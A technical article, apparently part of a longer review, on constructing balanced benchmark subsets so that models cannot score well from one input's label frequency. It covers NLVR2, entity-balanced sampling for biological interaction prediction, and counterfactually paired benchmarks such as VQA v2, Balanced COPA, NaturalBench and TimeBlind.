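Anyone who subsamples should choose the items before seeing any model's answers and publish the item identifiers. Otherwise, two research groups could report scores on different subsets under the same name.

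### More than two labels

The method extends naturally to *k* labels by keeping inputs that occur equally often with every label. A rule that uses only the input then scores exactly 1/*k*, by the same argument as before.

Inputs that occur with every label quickly become rare as the number of labels grows. With *k* labels, an input must occur in at least *k* items. If all labels are equally likely, the probability that *k* items have *k* different labels is *k*!/*k*ᵏ, which is 50% for two labels, 22% for three and 9% for four.

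A less demanding option is to keep inputs that occur equally often with at least two of the labels. If an SNLI sentence occurs once with "contradiction" and once with "neutral", a rule that uses only that sentence gets at most one of the two items right, and neither if it predicts "entailment". The expected score from one input is then at most 50% rather than an exact number, which makes the results harder to interpret.

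### Development data, test data and hidden labels

Because the procedure uses the correct answers, anyone can apply it to a development set with published labels, but only the organisers can apply it to a hidden test set. Suhr and Artzi created subsets for the NLVR2 development set and both test sets, including the unreleased test set.

Organisers of a hidden test should report scores on the subsets without publishing lists of the items in them. Two items with the same image pair have opposite labels if they are in the balanced subset and the same label if they are in the unbalanced one, so a competitor who had the lists and worked out one answer would know the other.

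The procedure can also select training items, but that changes what a model can learn instead of testing what it has learned.

### What happens to the sentences

Removing items to balance one input can create a bias in another. In this example, each sentence starts out with one "true" item and one "false" item:

| Picture | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | There is a stove. | true |
| Garden | There is a stove. | false |
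| Kitchen | There is a dog. | false |
| Hallway | There is a dog. | true |

Only the kitchen occurs with both labels, so the balanced subset consists of the first and third items. In this subset, the sentence about the stove occurs only with "true" and the sentence about the dog only with "false", so a rule that uses only the sentence could label both items correctly.

#### Why NLVR2 mostly avoids this

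The reason is that both writers had to pick exactly two of the same four image pairs. Suppose that the first writer picked A and B, and the second picked A and C:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | true | true | false | false |
| Second sentence | true | false | true | false |

The balanced subset keeps B and C, the image pairs on which the two sentences' labels differ. Each sentence is "true" for one of these pairs and "false" for the other, so a model can't infer the label from the sentence alone.

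This works for any choice the writers make. Let *k* be the number of image pairs that both of them picked. Each writer picked 2 − *k* image pairs that the other did not, so each sentence has 2 − *k* "true" items and 2 − *k* "false" items in the balanced subset. The unbalanced subset keeps the *k* image pairs that both writers picked and the *k* that neither picked, so each sentence has *k* "true" items and *k* "false" items there.

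The argument needs all eight items, but Suhr and colleagues removed some when they checked the labels. If they had removed the item that combines the second sentence with C, C would have only one label left and would drop out of the balanced subset. Only B would remain, with "true" for the first sentence and "false" for the second.

A rough calculation suggests that this happened fairly often. The 2,018 development sentences would have produced 8,072 items if each had kept all four, but 6,982 remain, about 86%. If the removals were independent, both items of an image pair would survive about 75% of the time. So when the writers agreed on exactly one choice, as in the example, an image pair in the balanced subset would lack its counterpart about 25% of the time.

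These leftovers would help a model only if something in the wording predicted which label remained. No such pattern is obvious, but the design does not rule it out.

#### Checking another dataset

Most datasets lack this two-of-four rule, so the other inputs need checking after extraction. One check is to group the balanced subset by sentence and count the sentences that occur with only one label. This finds repeated sentences, but not patterns shared by different sentences, such as a tendency for sentences about unusual objects to be false.

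To look for such patterns, one can run a sentence-only model on the balanced subset. If it scores well above 50%, models can still guess the labels from the sentences, and a good score on the subset does not show that they use the images. Removing more items can sometimes fix this, but choosing items so that several inputs are balanced at once is harder.

### Asking about each item separately

A model should never see both items of a balanced image pair together. If it knows or suspects that their answers are opposite, it can answer one and infer the other.

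Suppose that a model can identify the correct label for half of the items, independently, and guesses on the rest. If it receives the items separately, it scores 75%. If it receives both items in a pair together and can use the fact that their labels differ, identifying one label is enough to get both right. It can identify at least one label in 75% of the image pairs and guesses correctly on half of the others, so it scores 87.5%, even though it is no better at interpreting the photographs.

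Each item therefore needs its own conversation. Neither item should appear as a worked example in the other's prompt, which can easily happen when a program draws examples at random from the same file. If the model is an agent with memory or file access, evaluators should make sure it cannot look up the rest of the subset.

### The released files

Suhr and Artzi added the balanced and unbalanced subsets to the official NLVR2 release and published a notebook with their analysis code. Other researchers have since used the subsets. For example, *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (2021) reports accuracy on both subsets of the public test set.

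LMMs-Lab's *NLVR2*, a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, has separate folders for the balanced and unbalanced items. The balanced development items are in `balanced_dev.json`. Suhr and Artzi report item counts only for the development subsets, but the two test sets are almost the same size as the development set and were built the same way, so their balanced subsets probably contain about 2,300 items each.

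Before using any such file, it is worth checking that every image pair occurs exactly twice, once with each label, and that no item appears in both subsets. For the development set, the balanced file should contain 2,300 items and the unbalanced file 3,562. Always answering "true" should score exactly 50% on the balanced file, and any other result means that items are missing or the labels were loaded incorrectly.

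## Balancing several repeated inputs at once

The NLVR2 procedure balances the image pairs and relies on the writing task to balance the sentences. Most datasets about biological interactions have no such task. In drug-target prediction, for example, each item pairs a drug with a protein, and the label is "positive" if the drug binds to the protein and "negative" if it doesn't. Each drug occurs with many proteins and each protein with many drugs, so a model might guess the label from the drug alone or the protein alone. To test whether the model relates the two, researchers need a subset in which every drug and every protein has equal numbers of positive and negative items.

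### Why balancing the drugs can unbalance the proteins

Take three drugs and three proteins, with a plus sign for each pair that binds:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | + | + | − |
| D2 | + | − | − |
| D3 | − | + | − |

To balance the drugs alone, we keep one positive and one negative item for each. D1 loses one of its two positives at random, and D2 and D3 each lose one of their two negatives. This is one of the eight possible results:

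| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | + | | − |
| D2 | + | | − |
| D3 | | + | − |

Every drug now has one item of each label, but each protein's items all have the same label. A rule that uses only the protein can therefore get all six items right, compared with at most seven of nine in the full table. It can also get all six right in one other draw, and four or five in the rest. Balancing the proteins afterward doesn't help, because in the draw shown it would remove every item.

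One subset is balanced for both drugs and proteins. P3 must be removed because it has no positive items, and D1 must then be removed because it has only positives left. The four remaining items pair D2 and D3 with P1 and P2, and each drug and each protein has one positive and one negative item. In a large dataset, removing inputs that have only one kind of label is not enough, because most of the others have unequal counts of positives and negatives, and every item removed to correct a drug's counts also changes a protein's.

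One-sided balance also occurs in practice. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TAPB*, examined training data from BindingDB, a database of measured binding strengths, and compared the labels with 1,000 random reshufflings. The drugs' labels were at least as even as in nearly every reshuffling, while many proteins had only positive or only negative items. Balancing the drugs alone would produce this pattern.

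### Why equal class totals are not enough

Researchers in this field often balance only the totals, by using as many negative items as positive ones. The dataset for *Struct2Graph*, a model that predicts whether two proteins interact, has 4,698 positive and 5,036 negative items. Yet 3,453 of its 3,677 proteins occur only in positive items, so all the negative items use only the other 224. A rule that labels every item containing one of the 3,453 as positive is always correct for those items.

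Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, measure how far such rules can get with what they call *degree ratio classifiers*. An input's degree ratio is the share of its known items that are positive. The simplest of these classifiers looks at one input, such as the protein, and uses its degree ratio as the score for every pair that contains it. Another version combines the inputs, giving more weight to those with more positive items. For a drug *d* and a protein *t*, with degree ratios *r* and numbers of positive items *p*, the score is

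(*r*_d × *p*_d + *r*_t × *p*_t) / (*p*_d + *p*_t).

Suppose a drug has eight positive items and two negative ones, and a protein has one positive and three negative. Their degree ratios are 0.8 and 0.25, and the pair scores 0.74 in a calculation that uses no chemistry.

Researchers usually use *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare models that produce scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

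AUC compares positives with negatives one pair at a time, so randomly discarding negatives to balance the classes leaves it unchanged on average. A frequency rule that does well on the full test set will do equally well on the class-balanced one.

Three groups of researchers have compared simple frequency rules with published models:

- Hinnerichs and Hoehndorf (2021), in *DTI-Voodoo*, ranked proteins by their number of known drugs and predicted the same proteins for every drug.
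- Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, used a model that sees only how many positive and negative items each input has.
- Dunham and Ganapathiraju (2021), in *Benchmark Evaluation of Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction Algorithms*, counted how many more positive than negative training items each protein had, and added the counts for the two proteins.

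| Comparison | AUC of frequency rule | AUC of published model |
|---|---|---|
| Hinnerichs and Hoehndorf, drug-target pairs | 0.84 | 0.93 (DTIGEMS+) |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, drug-target pairs | 0.86 | 0.86 (DeepPurpose) |
| Dunham and Ganapathiraju, protein pairs | 0.915 | 0.934 (best of 36) |

A similar score doesn't prove that a model uses the same rule, but Chatterjee and colleagues have more direct evidence. They randomly reassigned the chemical structures and protein sequences in DeepPurpose's training data while keeping each input's label counts, and the model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. They also tested MolTrans, which scored 0.95 on new pairs of familiar molecules and proteins, well above the frequency rule's 0.83. It scored only 0.57 when both the molecule and the protein were new.

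### Entity-balanced sampling

Ahmadian and colleagues call an input an *entity* and their method *entity-balanced sampling*. The method searches for a large subset in which every input appears in roughly equal numbers of positive and negative items. It works with any number of inputs per item and has five steps.

1. **Measure the balance of each input.** For an input with *p* positive and *n* negative items, the positive ratio is *r* = *p* / (*p* + *n*). Its entropy is

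   *H* = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*).

This is 1 for equal numbers of each label, 0.92 for a ratio of two to one, 0.47 for nine to one, and 0 if all the labels are the same.

2. **Measure the balance of the subset.** Average the entropies of the drugs, weighting each drug by its number of positive items. Do the same for the proteins, then take the mean of the two averages.

3. **Choose a starting set.** Keep all the positive items and add negative ones, one at a time, until there are equal numbers of both. The probability of choosing a negative item is proportional to the sum of (*p* − *n*) over its inputs, so it is highest for inputs that still have many more positives than negatives. Update the counts after each choice.

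4. **Improve the set by simulated annealing.** This is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. Each move removes one positive and one negative item, or adds one of each. The search tries to maximise

   *H* + γ × (number of items),

   where *H* is now the entropy of the whole subset and γ (gamma) is a positive number chosen by the researcher.

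5. **Repeat and average.** Different random choices produce different subsets of the same test set. Score the model on many of them and report the mean.

In the 3 × 3 table, step 3 starts with the four positive items. D2 has one of these and P2 has two, so the negative item that combines them gets a weight of three. The item with D3 and P1 also gets three, D1 with P3 gets two, and the other two negatives get one each. The two negatives with a weight of three are the ones in the four-item balanced subset, so the first choice has a 60% chance of being one of them. After a few choices, a weight can fall below zero, so a program needs a rule for this, such as treating any weight below zero as zero.

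#### How γ trades balance for size

Without the size term, the search could reach perfect balance with a tiny subset. The size term rewards it for keeping more items, at the cost of some imbalance. These are the best subsets of each size in the 3 × 3 table, with the values of γ for which the search should prefer them:

| Items kept | Highest possible entropy | Preferred when γ is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | below 0.014 |
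| 6 | 0.973 | between 0.014 and 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.929 | above 0.022 |

These values do not carry over to other datasets. Entropy cannot exceed 1, but the size term grows with the number of items, so at γ = 0.01 a thousand extra items would add 10 to the total and outweigh any loss of balance. Anyone using the method should therefore try several values and report the resulting entropy and subset size. On their drug-target data, Ahmadian and colleagues found that the choice of γ made little difference to either. The number of annealing steps mattered more, while the starting temperature and cooling rate, which control how readily the search accepts worse results, hardly mattered.

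Drug-target data also allow an exact solution. Each positive item is represented by an arrow from its drug to its protein, and each negative item by an arrow from its protein to its drug. A subset is perfectly balanced if every drug and protein has as many arrows coming in as going out. Finding the largest such subset is a minimum-cost circulation problem, which standard network-flow software can solve. In the 3 × 3 table, the solution is the loop from D2 to P1 to D3 to P2 and back to D2. This approach doesn't extend directly to items with three inputs, although simulated annealing can handle them.

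#### What balance guarantees

If the balance is exact, a rule that uses only one input has an AUC of exactly 0.5, for the same reason that its accuracy on NLVR2's balanced subset is exactly 50%. Simulated annealing usually produces only approximate balance, so the AUC is only guaranteed to be close to 0.5.

The guarantee is weaker for rules that combine the tendencies of both inputs. If a rule adds a score for the drug to a score for the protein, exact balance ensures only that positive and negative items have the same average score. With three drugs and three proteins, for example, the positives could score 1, 1 and −2 while all three negatives score 0. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.67. It is therefore better to run the combined degree ratio classifier on the finished subset and use its AUC as the baseline than to assume a baseline of 0.5.

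### Results under three evaluations

Ahmadian and colleagues trained each model as usual and then tested it in three ways. The *full* evaluation used every test item. The *balanced* evaluation kept all the positives and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives. The *entity-balanced* evaluation used subsets from their new method. They did this for three kinds of prediction:

| Task | Inputs in each item | Data | Source of negatives |
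|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-target | Drug, protein | 708 drugs, 1,512 proteins, 1,923 known interactions | All other pairs |
| Drug synergy | Two drugs, cancer cell line | 62 drugs, 93 cell lines, 46,748 combinations | Experiments |
| Virus-host | Virus, bacterial strain | Five datasets with 437 to 63,488 pairs | Experiments |

On the drug-target data, degree ratio classifiers matched or beat the leading model, MIDTI, under the full and balanced evaluations. Even a classifier that used only the protein did about as well as the more sophisticated models. Hinnerichs and Hoehndorf's AUC of 0.84 gives a rough idea of that performance, since their dataset has the same numbers of drugs, proteins and interactions. Under the entity-balanced evaluation, the degree ratio classifiers fell close to chance, and MIDTI's performance fell most of the way to theirs. The researchers had first corrected a flaw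 in MIDTI, which had computed its drug and protein features from all known interactions, including those in the test set.

Drug synergy models predict whether two drugs work better together against a type of cancer cell than their separate effects would suggest. Scores fell less on this task because the drugs and cell lines were more evenly balanced to begin with. The leading model, CCSynergy, held up fairly well, while scores for XGBoost, a general-purpose method that combines decision trees, fell sharply.

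Degree ratio classifiers also did well on all five virus-host datasets under the balanced evaluation but much worse under the entity-balanced one. In the *Escherichia coli* dataset, which the researchers studied most closely, a virus's degree ratio was a better predictor than a bacterium's. A conventionally trained neural network likewise relied more on features of the virus.

Ahmadian and colleagues have some evidence that the entity-balanced items are not too hard for every model. Models trained with UnbiasNet, a method that uses a different entity-balanced training set in each round, scored well under both the balanced and the entity-balanced evaluations. These models had the advantage of training on the same kind of subset as the test, but frequency alone could not have given them high scores on such subsets, so the subsets must contain something else to learn.

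The patterns these models learn may not be chemical or biological. In *One-hot news*, Çandır Soydemir, Kuru and colleagues (2026) replaced the drug and cell-line features in several published synergy models with arbitrary identifiers, and the models did about as well as before. A model with only identifiers can still learn that two drugs have worked with the same partners and predict that they will share others, much as a shopping site recommends products. Because this method uses all the inputs together, it can succeed on an entity-balanced subset. A high score there shows that a model uses more than each input's frequency, but not that it has learned about the molecules themselves.

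### Earlier ways to equalise the counts

Before entity-balanced sampling, researchers mostly equalised the counts by choosing the negative items carefully. This is easier when a dataset lists only known interactions, because almost any other pair can serve as a negative.

Najm, Azencott and colleagues (2021) balanced drugs and proteins at once in *Drug Target Identification with Machine Learning*, using 14,637 known interactions between 5,070 drugs and 2,670 proteins from the DrugBank database. Each drug and protein has a counter that starts at its number of known interactions. The algorithm takes the proteins in order, beginning with the highest counter, and pairs each with random drugs that are not known to bind to it and whose counters are above zero. Each pair becomes a negative example and lowers both counters by one. When every counter reaches zero, each drug and each protein has as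 many negatives as positives.

This works only if there are enough pairs to choose from. In the 3 × 3 table, P1 binds to two drugs and needs two negatives, but only one drug is left. This problem is less likely in a large dataset where most pairs have no known interaction.

When Najm and colleagues trained their model with random negatives, it wrongly predicted binding for 18.6% of the negative pairs involving proteins with more than 30 known drugs. When they used the balanced negatives instead, the error rate on these pairs was 9.0%. They also simulated a target search for each of 200 drugs by hiding a known target and ranking all the proteins. Balanced negatives reduced the number of false candidates for 106 drugs and increased it for nine. The number of true targets among the candidates barely changed, from 103 to 104, so the main benefit was fewer wasted experiments.

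A simpler method is to create negatives by shuffling the partners in the positive pairs. *Predicting the Fission Yeast Protein Interaction Network* describes doing this while keeping each protein's number of connections fixed. Lin and colleagues used shuffling to test what causes the bias. They selected positive pairs in which each drug and each protein appeared only once, then shuffled the drugs to create the negatives. For comparison, they built a second set in which the proteins had both labels but each drug had only one.

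Lin and colleagues trained the same model on each set and then replaced one of its inputs with random numbers. After training on the set with one-label drugs, the model still tended to group positive items together when the drug was its only real input. After training on the shuffled set, it did not do so with either input alone. The difference therefore came from the data. However, they judged the grouping from two-dimensional plots of the model's internal features, which are harder to interpret than a score.

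A looser method balances the counts only on average. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) proposes drawing each member of a negative pair with probability proportional to its number of connections. In *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026), this sampling lowered the average AUC from 0.77 to 0.51 for a rule that uses only the number of connections.

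#### Testing on unfamiliar inputs instead

Dunham and Ganapathiraju instead kept some proteins out of the training data altogether. They wanted to expose the problem of hub proteins, which have far more known interactions than others. In BioGRID, the database they used, 360 proteins have more than 100 known interactions each, and one has over 2,000, while more than 9,000 have ten or fewer. Random negatives are spread much more evenly across the proteins, so an item with a hub protein is usually positive.

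When both proteins in a test pair could also occur in training, the counting rule had an AUC of 0.915. Its AUC fell to 0.500 on pairs with held-out proteins, because it had no counts for them. The best published algorithm fell from 0.934 to 0.738. But a rule that estimated a protein's count from the most similar proteins in the training data still scored 0.707. Holding out proteins therefore removes most of the frequency information only if the researchers hold out similar proteins too. That can leave little data, especially when items have three inputs, and it rules out models that need data on some of a protein's connections. Entity-balanced sampling avoids these problems because familiar inputs can stay in the test set.

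### Measured negatives and untested pairs

Balancing the labels helps only if the labels are correct. In the drug-target dataset used by Ahmadian and colleagues, 708 drugs and 1,512 proteins form about 1.07 million pairs, of which 1,923 are known to interact. The researchers labeled the rest negative, although some may bind.

If researchers choose such negatives at random, few will be wrong, because real interactions are rare. Balanced sampling may increase the error rate because it more often selects drugs and proteins with many known partners. One protein in DrugBank, prostaglandin G/H synthase 2, has 109 known drugs, so Najm and colleagues' method needs another 109 that are assumed not to bind to it. Drugs that already have many targets are more likely than average to have another. But scientists have studied these drugs and proteins more than others, so they are more likely to have found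 any interaction that exists. It is hard to know which effect is larger without experiments on a sample of the chosen negatives.

A model loses credit when it correctly recognises an undiscovered interaction that is labelled as a negative. Such wrong negatives may explain part of MIDTI's decline. They can't explain the results for virus-host pairs, where the negatives came from experiments and the degree ratio classifiers still lost most of their advantage.

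Measured negatives are also often scarce, and scientists do not choose at random which pairs to test. In the BindingDB data that Chatterjee and colleagues studied, only 793 of 10,416 drug-like molecules and 667 of 1,391 proteins had both labels. A balanced subset would have to exclude the others, so it might represent the dataset poorly. A measured negative can also depend on the experiment. In BindingDB, it may mean only that the binding was weaker than a chosen cutoff. Dunham and Ganapathiraju point out that failing to detect an interaction between two proteins under one set of conditions doesn't prove that they never interact.

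Chatterjee and colleagues combined measured and untested negatives in their training data. For the untested negatives, they chose pairs far apart in the network of known interactions, assuming that such pairs are unlikely to bind. But *Negative sampling strategies impact the prediction of scale-free biomolecular network interactions* reports that this distance correlates strongly with the number of connections a pair has, so selecting by distance can bring back the frequency differences that balancing is meant to remove. Anyone who mixes the two kinds of negatives should recheck the counts afterward and report scores for each kind separately.

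The safest design is to test every combination. The *E. coli* dataset covers 402 bacterial strains and 94 viruses, with measurements for all 37,788 possible pairs. Scientists' choices about which pairs to test therefore can't have affected the labels, and no pair is labeled negative because nobody tested it. Some viruses and bacteria are still positive more often than others, so balancing remains necessary, but the search can use any of the 29,975 measured negatives.

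## Writing new items when too few inputs repeat

Extraction works only if enough inputs already occur with both labels, and in many benchmarks few do. In one test set of 12,321 yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, 92.65% of the items have no counterpart with the same question and the opposite answer, so extraction would leave only about 900 items. The alternative is to keep the input that needs balancing and rewrite the rest of the item so that the answer reverses.

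### Changing the picture and keeping the question

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, wrote new items for the clip-art collection, whose questions often gave away the answer. People tended to ask about the leaves on a tree only when it had none, so answering "no" to every question that began "Are there leaves on" was correct 98% of the time. The answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the clip-art library contained no rain.

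The researchers gave paid online workers a scene, a question and its answer, and asked them to edit the scene until the answer flipped. For the question "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, and the question still had to make sense afterward. To change the answer to "no" for a question about whether the woman was sitting on the couch, a worker could make her stand up but could not delete her.

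The workers received 17,760 scenes and made counterparts for all but 2,137 (12%), which they could not flip with the limited library. Ten other people then answered the question for each new scene in the test set. In the finished test set, 20.48% of items have no counterpart with the opposite answer. The workers could not flip some of these scenes, but in most cases the ten people's most common answer was not the one the worker had intended.

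Zhang and colleagues trained one version of each model on the original items and another on the balanced ones, then tested both versions on both kinds of items. One model received only the question. Another also received a summary of the whole scene, and a third received details of the objects the question mentions.

| Model | Original test, trained on original items | Original test, trained on balanced items | Balanced test, trained on original items | Balanced test, trained on balanced items |
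|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 68.67 | 68.67 | 63.85 | 63.85 |
| Question only | 78.90 | 60.80 | 65.98 | 63.33 |
| Question and whole scene | 78.49 | 69.19 | 65.89 | 71.03 |
| Question and relevant objects | 79.20 | 72.80 | 68.08 | 74.65 |

The constant answer is "yes" on the original test and "no" on the balanced one. It scores well above 50% even on the balanced test because the scoring gives partial credit when the ten people disagree and because some items have no counterpart.

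On the original test, the best model trained on original items beat the question-only model by just 0.3 points, so the scenes added almost nothing. Training on balanced items reduced the question-only model's score on this test from 78.90% to 60.80%, which is worse than always answering "yes". The best model scored 72.80%, so the scenes now added 12 points. That score was 6.4 points lower than with training on original items, because a learned bias helps on a test that shares it.

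#### Finding a similar photograph

Photographs are harder to edit than clip art, so in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) had workers look for different photographs. This produced VQA v2, a balanced version of a popular benchmark of questions about photographs. For each item, a worker saw the question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, then picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. For example, if the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant and the answer was "red", the worker would look for a hydrant of another colour.

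For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the object the question asked about was too small to affect which photographs counted as similar. In other cases the opposite answer was rare in the world, as with a banana that is not yellow. Ten new workers then answered each question for its new photograph, and in about 9% of cases their most common answer was the same as the original answer.

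Goyal and colleagues added about 479,000 new items, roughly doubling the benchmark to 1.1 million, and had to collect nearly five million new answers. They kept the original items that had no counterpart, so VQA v2 is more balanced than its predecessor, but not fully. A question-only model trained on VQA v2 still scored 67.01% on the yes/no items, compared with 61.20% for always answering "yes".

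Models trained on the original items scored lower on the balanced items than on the original ones. The question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and MCB, a leading model of the time that used both inputs, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Training on the same number of balanced items raised MCB to 56.08% but left the question-only model at 41.47%, so MCB was evidently using the photographs more. These scores, like those for the clip-art scenes, are now only of historical interest.

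### Keeping the answer options and changing the rest

In multiple-choice benchmarks, the bias is often in the answer options. The new item then keeps the same options but changes the text before them so the other option becomes correct.

#### Negating a claim

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this for a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason for it, and the task is to choose which of two further statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct choice is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

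BERT, a language model from 2018, answered 77% of the test items correctly in its best run, only three points below people without training in the task. But its best run still reached 71% when it was given only the two statements to choose between, without the rest of the item. One clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of the items. Choosing that statement was right in 61% of those items.

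The test's makers wrote every wrong statement to support the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could reverse the correct answer by negating the claim. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct choice becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google. This took unusually little work, because the negations of most claims were already elsewhere in the dataset and a native English speaker wrote the rest.

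After training on the original items, BERT was tested on a mix of original items and their negated copies. Its best score fell to 53%, and its median over 20 runs fell from 71.2% to 50.5%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. However, the copies also test whether a model detects negation. A model that ignores the "not" in a claim will choose the same statement for an item and its copy and score 50%, even if it can follow arguments in other respects. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) suggest in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* that BERT's known insensitivity to negation may partly explain the result.

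#### Writing a new premise

Kavumba and colleagues worked on COPA, a benchmark of everyday cause and effect. Each item has a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect. Negating the premise would not usually make the other alternative correct, so people had to write new premises:

| Premise | Correct cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|
| The woman hummed to herself. | She was in a good mood. | She was nervous. |
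| The woman trembled. | She was nervous. | She was in a good mood. |

Five fluent English speakers wrote a mirrored item for each of the 500 training items, and the result is called Balanced COPA. Their guidelines were to stay close to the original premise in wording, length and style, and to avoid obvious associations between the premise and the correct alternative.

The new items were slightly harder for people. In samples of 100, the majority of three workers chose the correct answer for every original item and for 97% of the balanced ones. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the original items and 0.80 for the balanced ones. A hurried reader could easily miss the change in one item. The original premise was about receiving a package in the mail, and the correct effect was that the narrator became curious. The mirrored premise says "someone's package",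 and the correct effect is that the narrator took it to the post office.

Kavumba and colleagues trained models on the original or the balanced items and tested them on COPA's 500 original test items. They called a test item easy if a model that saw only the alternatives got it right in all three runs, and hard otherwise. That model's average accuracy was 59.6%. RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT.

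| Model and training items | All 500 | Easy (190) | Hard (310) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 500 original | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT, 1,000 balanced | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, 500 original | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 balanced | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

After training on balanced items, both models did about equally well on easy and hard items, so they seem to have relied less on clues in the alternatives. The improvement on hard items is less impressive because the balanced training set was twice as large. When trained on only 500 balanced items, BERT scored 72.8% on the hard items and RoBERTa 85.4%, almost the same as when trained on 500 original items.

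The test items in this experiment are not balanced, so the experiment shows how balanced training changes a model. To test a current model, one could instead use the 1,000 items of Balanced COPA, if the model did not train on them. COPA itself is no longer very difficult for models. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) describes it as difficult "until only recently", and the best system had reached almost 85% by 2019.

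Balancing the alternatives also leaves some shortcuts available. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, report that models tend to choose the alternative closest in meaning to the premise, and that earlier ways of balancing individual words do not prevent this. A new premise is often close in meaning to its own correct answer, so a model can use this shortcut to answer both items of a pair correctly.

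The test set in *Doing Good or Doing Right?* pairs items that have the same premise and alternatives but different questions. Five writers added a new alternative to each of COPA's 500 test items, so that one alternative is a plausible cause of the premise and the other a plausible effect. If the premise is that a man broke his toe, the cause might be that he dropped a hammer on his foot and the effect that he went to hospital. One item asks for the cause and the other asks for the effect, which reverses the answer. Both alternatives are related to the premise, so a model has to work out which is the cause and which is the effect.

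### Building whole groups of items

Recent benchmarks for models that handle images or video often use groups of items that their makers designed to balance each other from the start. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, use two videos and two questions in each group:

| | Video in which a girl speeds up | Video in which she slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Does the girl gradually speed up? | yes | no |
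| Does the girl gradually slow down? | no | yes |

Every row and column contains both labels, as in the earlier balanced subset of two drugs and two proteins. VQA v2 balances the questions but not the photographs.

#### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses the same two-by-two design with photographs, and its makers automated much of the work:

1. They searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs that confused CLIP and similar models, which score how well a caption fits an image. A pair qualified if the model matched a photograph with the other photograph's caption.
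2. People removed pairs in which one caption described both photographs.
3. ChatGPT received the two captions and wrote questions with opposite answers for the two photographs.
4. Two people answered each question for each photograph, and the researchers kept an item only if both agreed on the correct answer.

Step 4 caught questions such as whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, where the answer was "yes" for both photographs. The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 items in 1,900 groups. The human checking took about 500 hours at $14 an hour, which comes to less than a dollar per item.

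To check the balance, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 without the photographs on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Its scores stayed at chance, although the same procedure had raised them well above chance on six older benchmarks.

#### Minimal video pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents about 55,000 items from nine sources. Each item has a counterpart with a similar video, the same question and the opposite answer. For example, the question might be whether a ball falls off a table, with one video in which it falls and one in which it stops at the edge.

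*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) lists first-person video, recordings of robots and simulated physics tests among the benchmark's sources. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* describes the pairing as automatic, which explains how the benchmark can be so large. The leaderboard uses a smaller version of the benchmark with about 5,000 items.

#### TimeBlind

TimeBlind is much smaller, with 600 groups and 2,400 items. GPT-5 wrote the questions and descriptions of two videos that differed only in timing. The researchers then recorded 57.7% of the videos, found 24.0% online and simulated 18.3%. Two people reviewed each group and had to approve all four items. Reviewing took 62.2 hours, or about six minutes for each group in the finished benchmark, not counting the time spent making the videos.

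#### Scores on these benchmarks

The figures below include a stricter score, the percentage of groups in which every answer is correct. Random guessing would get 6.3% on groups of four and 25% on pairs.

| Benchmark | Model | Single items | Whole groups | People, whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench | OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 92.1% |
| NaturalBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 92.1% |
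| TimeBlind | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% | 98.2% |
| TimeBlind | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% | 98.2% |
| Minimal video pairs | Best open model, June 2025 | | 40.2% | 92.9% |

Scores on NaturalBench rose quickly. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got 39.6% of the groups right, and o3 got 55.1% the following year. The table doesn't include the stronger models that Google and OpenAI have released since, so it doesn't show what the best models can do now.

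On TimeBlind, the models received only one frame per second of video, which could make speed hard to judge. But Li and colleagues report that results stayed poor with more frames or more reasoning, and that GPT-5 gained only 3.3 points.

Researchers still use both written pairs and selection from existing items. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cites TimeBlind and minimal video pairs as benchmarks that prevent models from answering by appearance alone. It also describes projects that filter existing benchmarks, including *Video-Index* (2026), which audits 115 video benchmarks for shortcuts. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adapts minimal video pairs for a new purpose, testing models that process video but cannot read questions.

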